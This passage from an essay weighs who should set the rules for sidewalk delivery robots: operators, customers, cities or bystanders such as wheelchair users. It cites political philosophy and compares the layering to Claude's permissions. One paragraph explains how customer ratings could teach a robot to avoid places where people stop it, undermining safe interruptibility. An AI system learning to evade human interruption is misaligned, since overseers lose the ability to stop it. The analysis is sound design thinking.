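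But Stilz has in mind an international regulator, whereas a delivery company would be judging complaints about itself, and it earns more when its robots don't wait. Complaining also takes time and confidence. Fung and Gray summarise an argument by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power, often because its alternatives are worse. For example, a wheelchair user may have no other pavement to use, while a customer can switch to another app.

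The amount of material would be a problem too. If each of 3,000 robots recorded 20 reactions a day, and an employee needed 30 seconds to watch each one, watching them all would take 500 hours of work daily. In practice the company would review a sample, and the software or manager that picked the sample would influence whose reactions anyone saw. Meanwhile, the robot would have to store footage of strangers, and it would keep squeezing past people until somebody changed its policy.

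### Combining the rules

The rules can serve different purposes. A city could set limits that no customer or operator can override, such as a ban on entering pavement where the robot would leave too little room for a wheelchair. Anyone's distress could stop the robot in situations the city hadn't foreseen. Within those limits, the robot could learn from customers about matters that mainly concern them, such as where to leave the bag. Anthropic uses similar layers for Claude. Businesses can adjust the model's behaviour within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust it further within the bounds a business allows.

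In the encounter, the robot would then wait without the wheelchair user first having to grimace. The combination also fits Stilz's view that we should protect outsiders by limiting what an organisation may do, not by giving them a vote on everything it does.

It doesn't settle who should write the limits. Wheelchair users are a small minority of a city's voters, so a council could outvote them much as the teenagers did. Valentini (2024) argues in *Who Should Decide?* that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle fits every case. For pavement width, it may be enough for a city to set a legal minimum and let anyone report a robot that breaks it. Residents have a stronger claim to a vote on whether the robots should be there at all.

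Customers' ratings could also undo the separation between stopping the robot and training it. If people on one street often stop the robot, dinners arrive late, ratings fall, and the robot learns to avoid the street, even if its learning method is safely interruptible. The operator could subtract the time spent stopped from delivery times before using them for training, but there is no equally simple way to remove the effect of a cold dinner from a rating.

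Small burdens can also go unrecorded. The commuter pressed against the fence shows no distress, and the robot may have broken no rule. But if it inconveniences 20 such commuters on one trip, at −0.5 each, they lose 10 in total so that one customer can gain 1. Neither the distress signal nor the customer's rating would reflect that loss. The city could tighten its limits to prevent it, but someone would first have to count the affected commuters.
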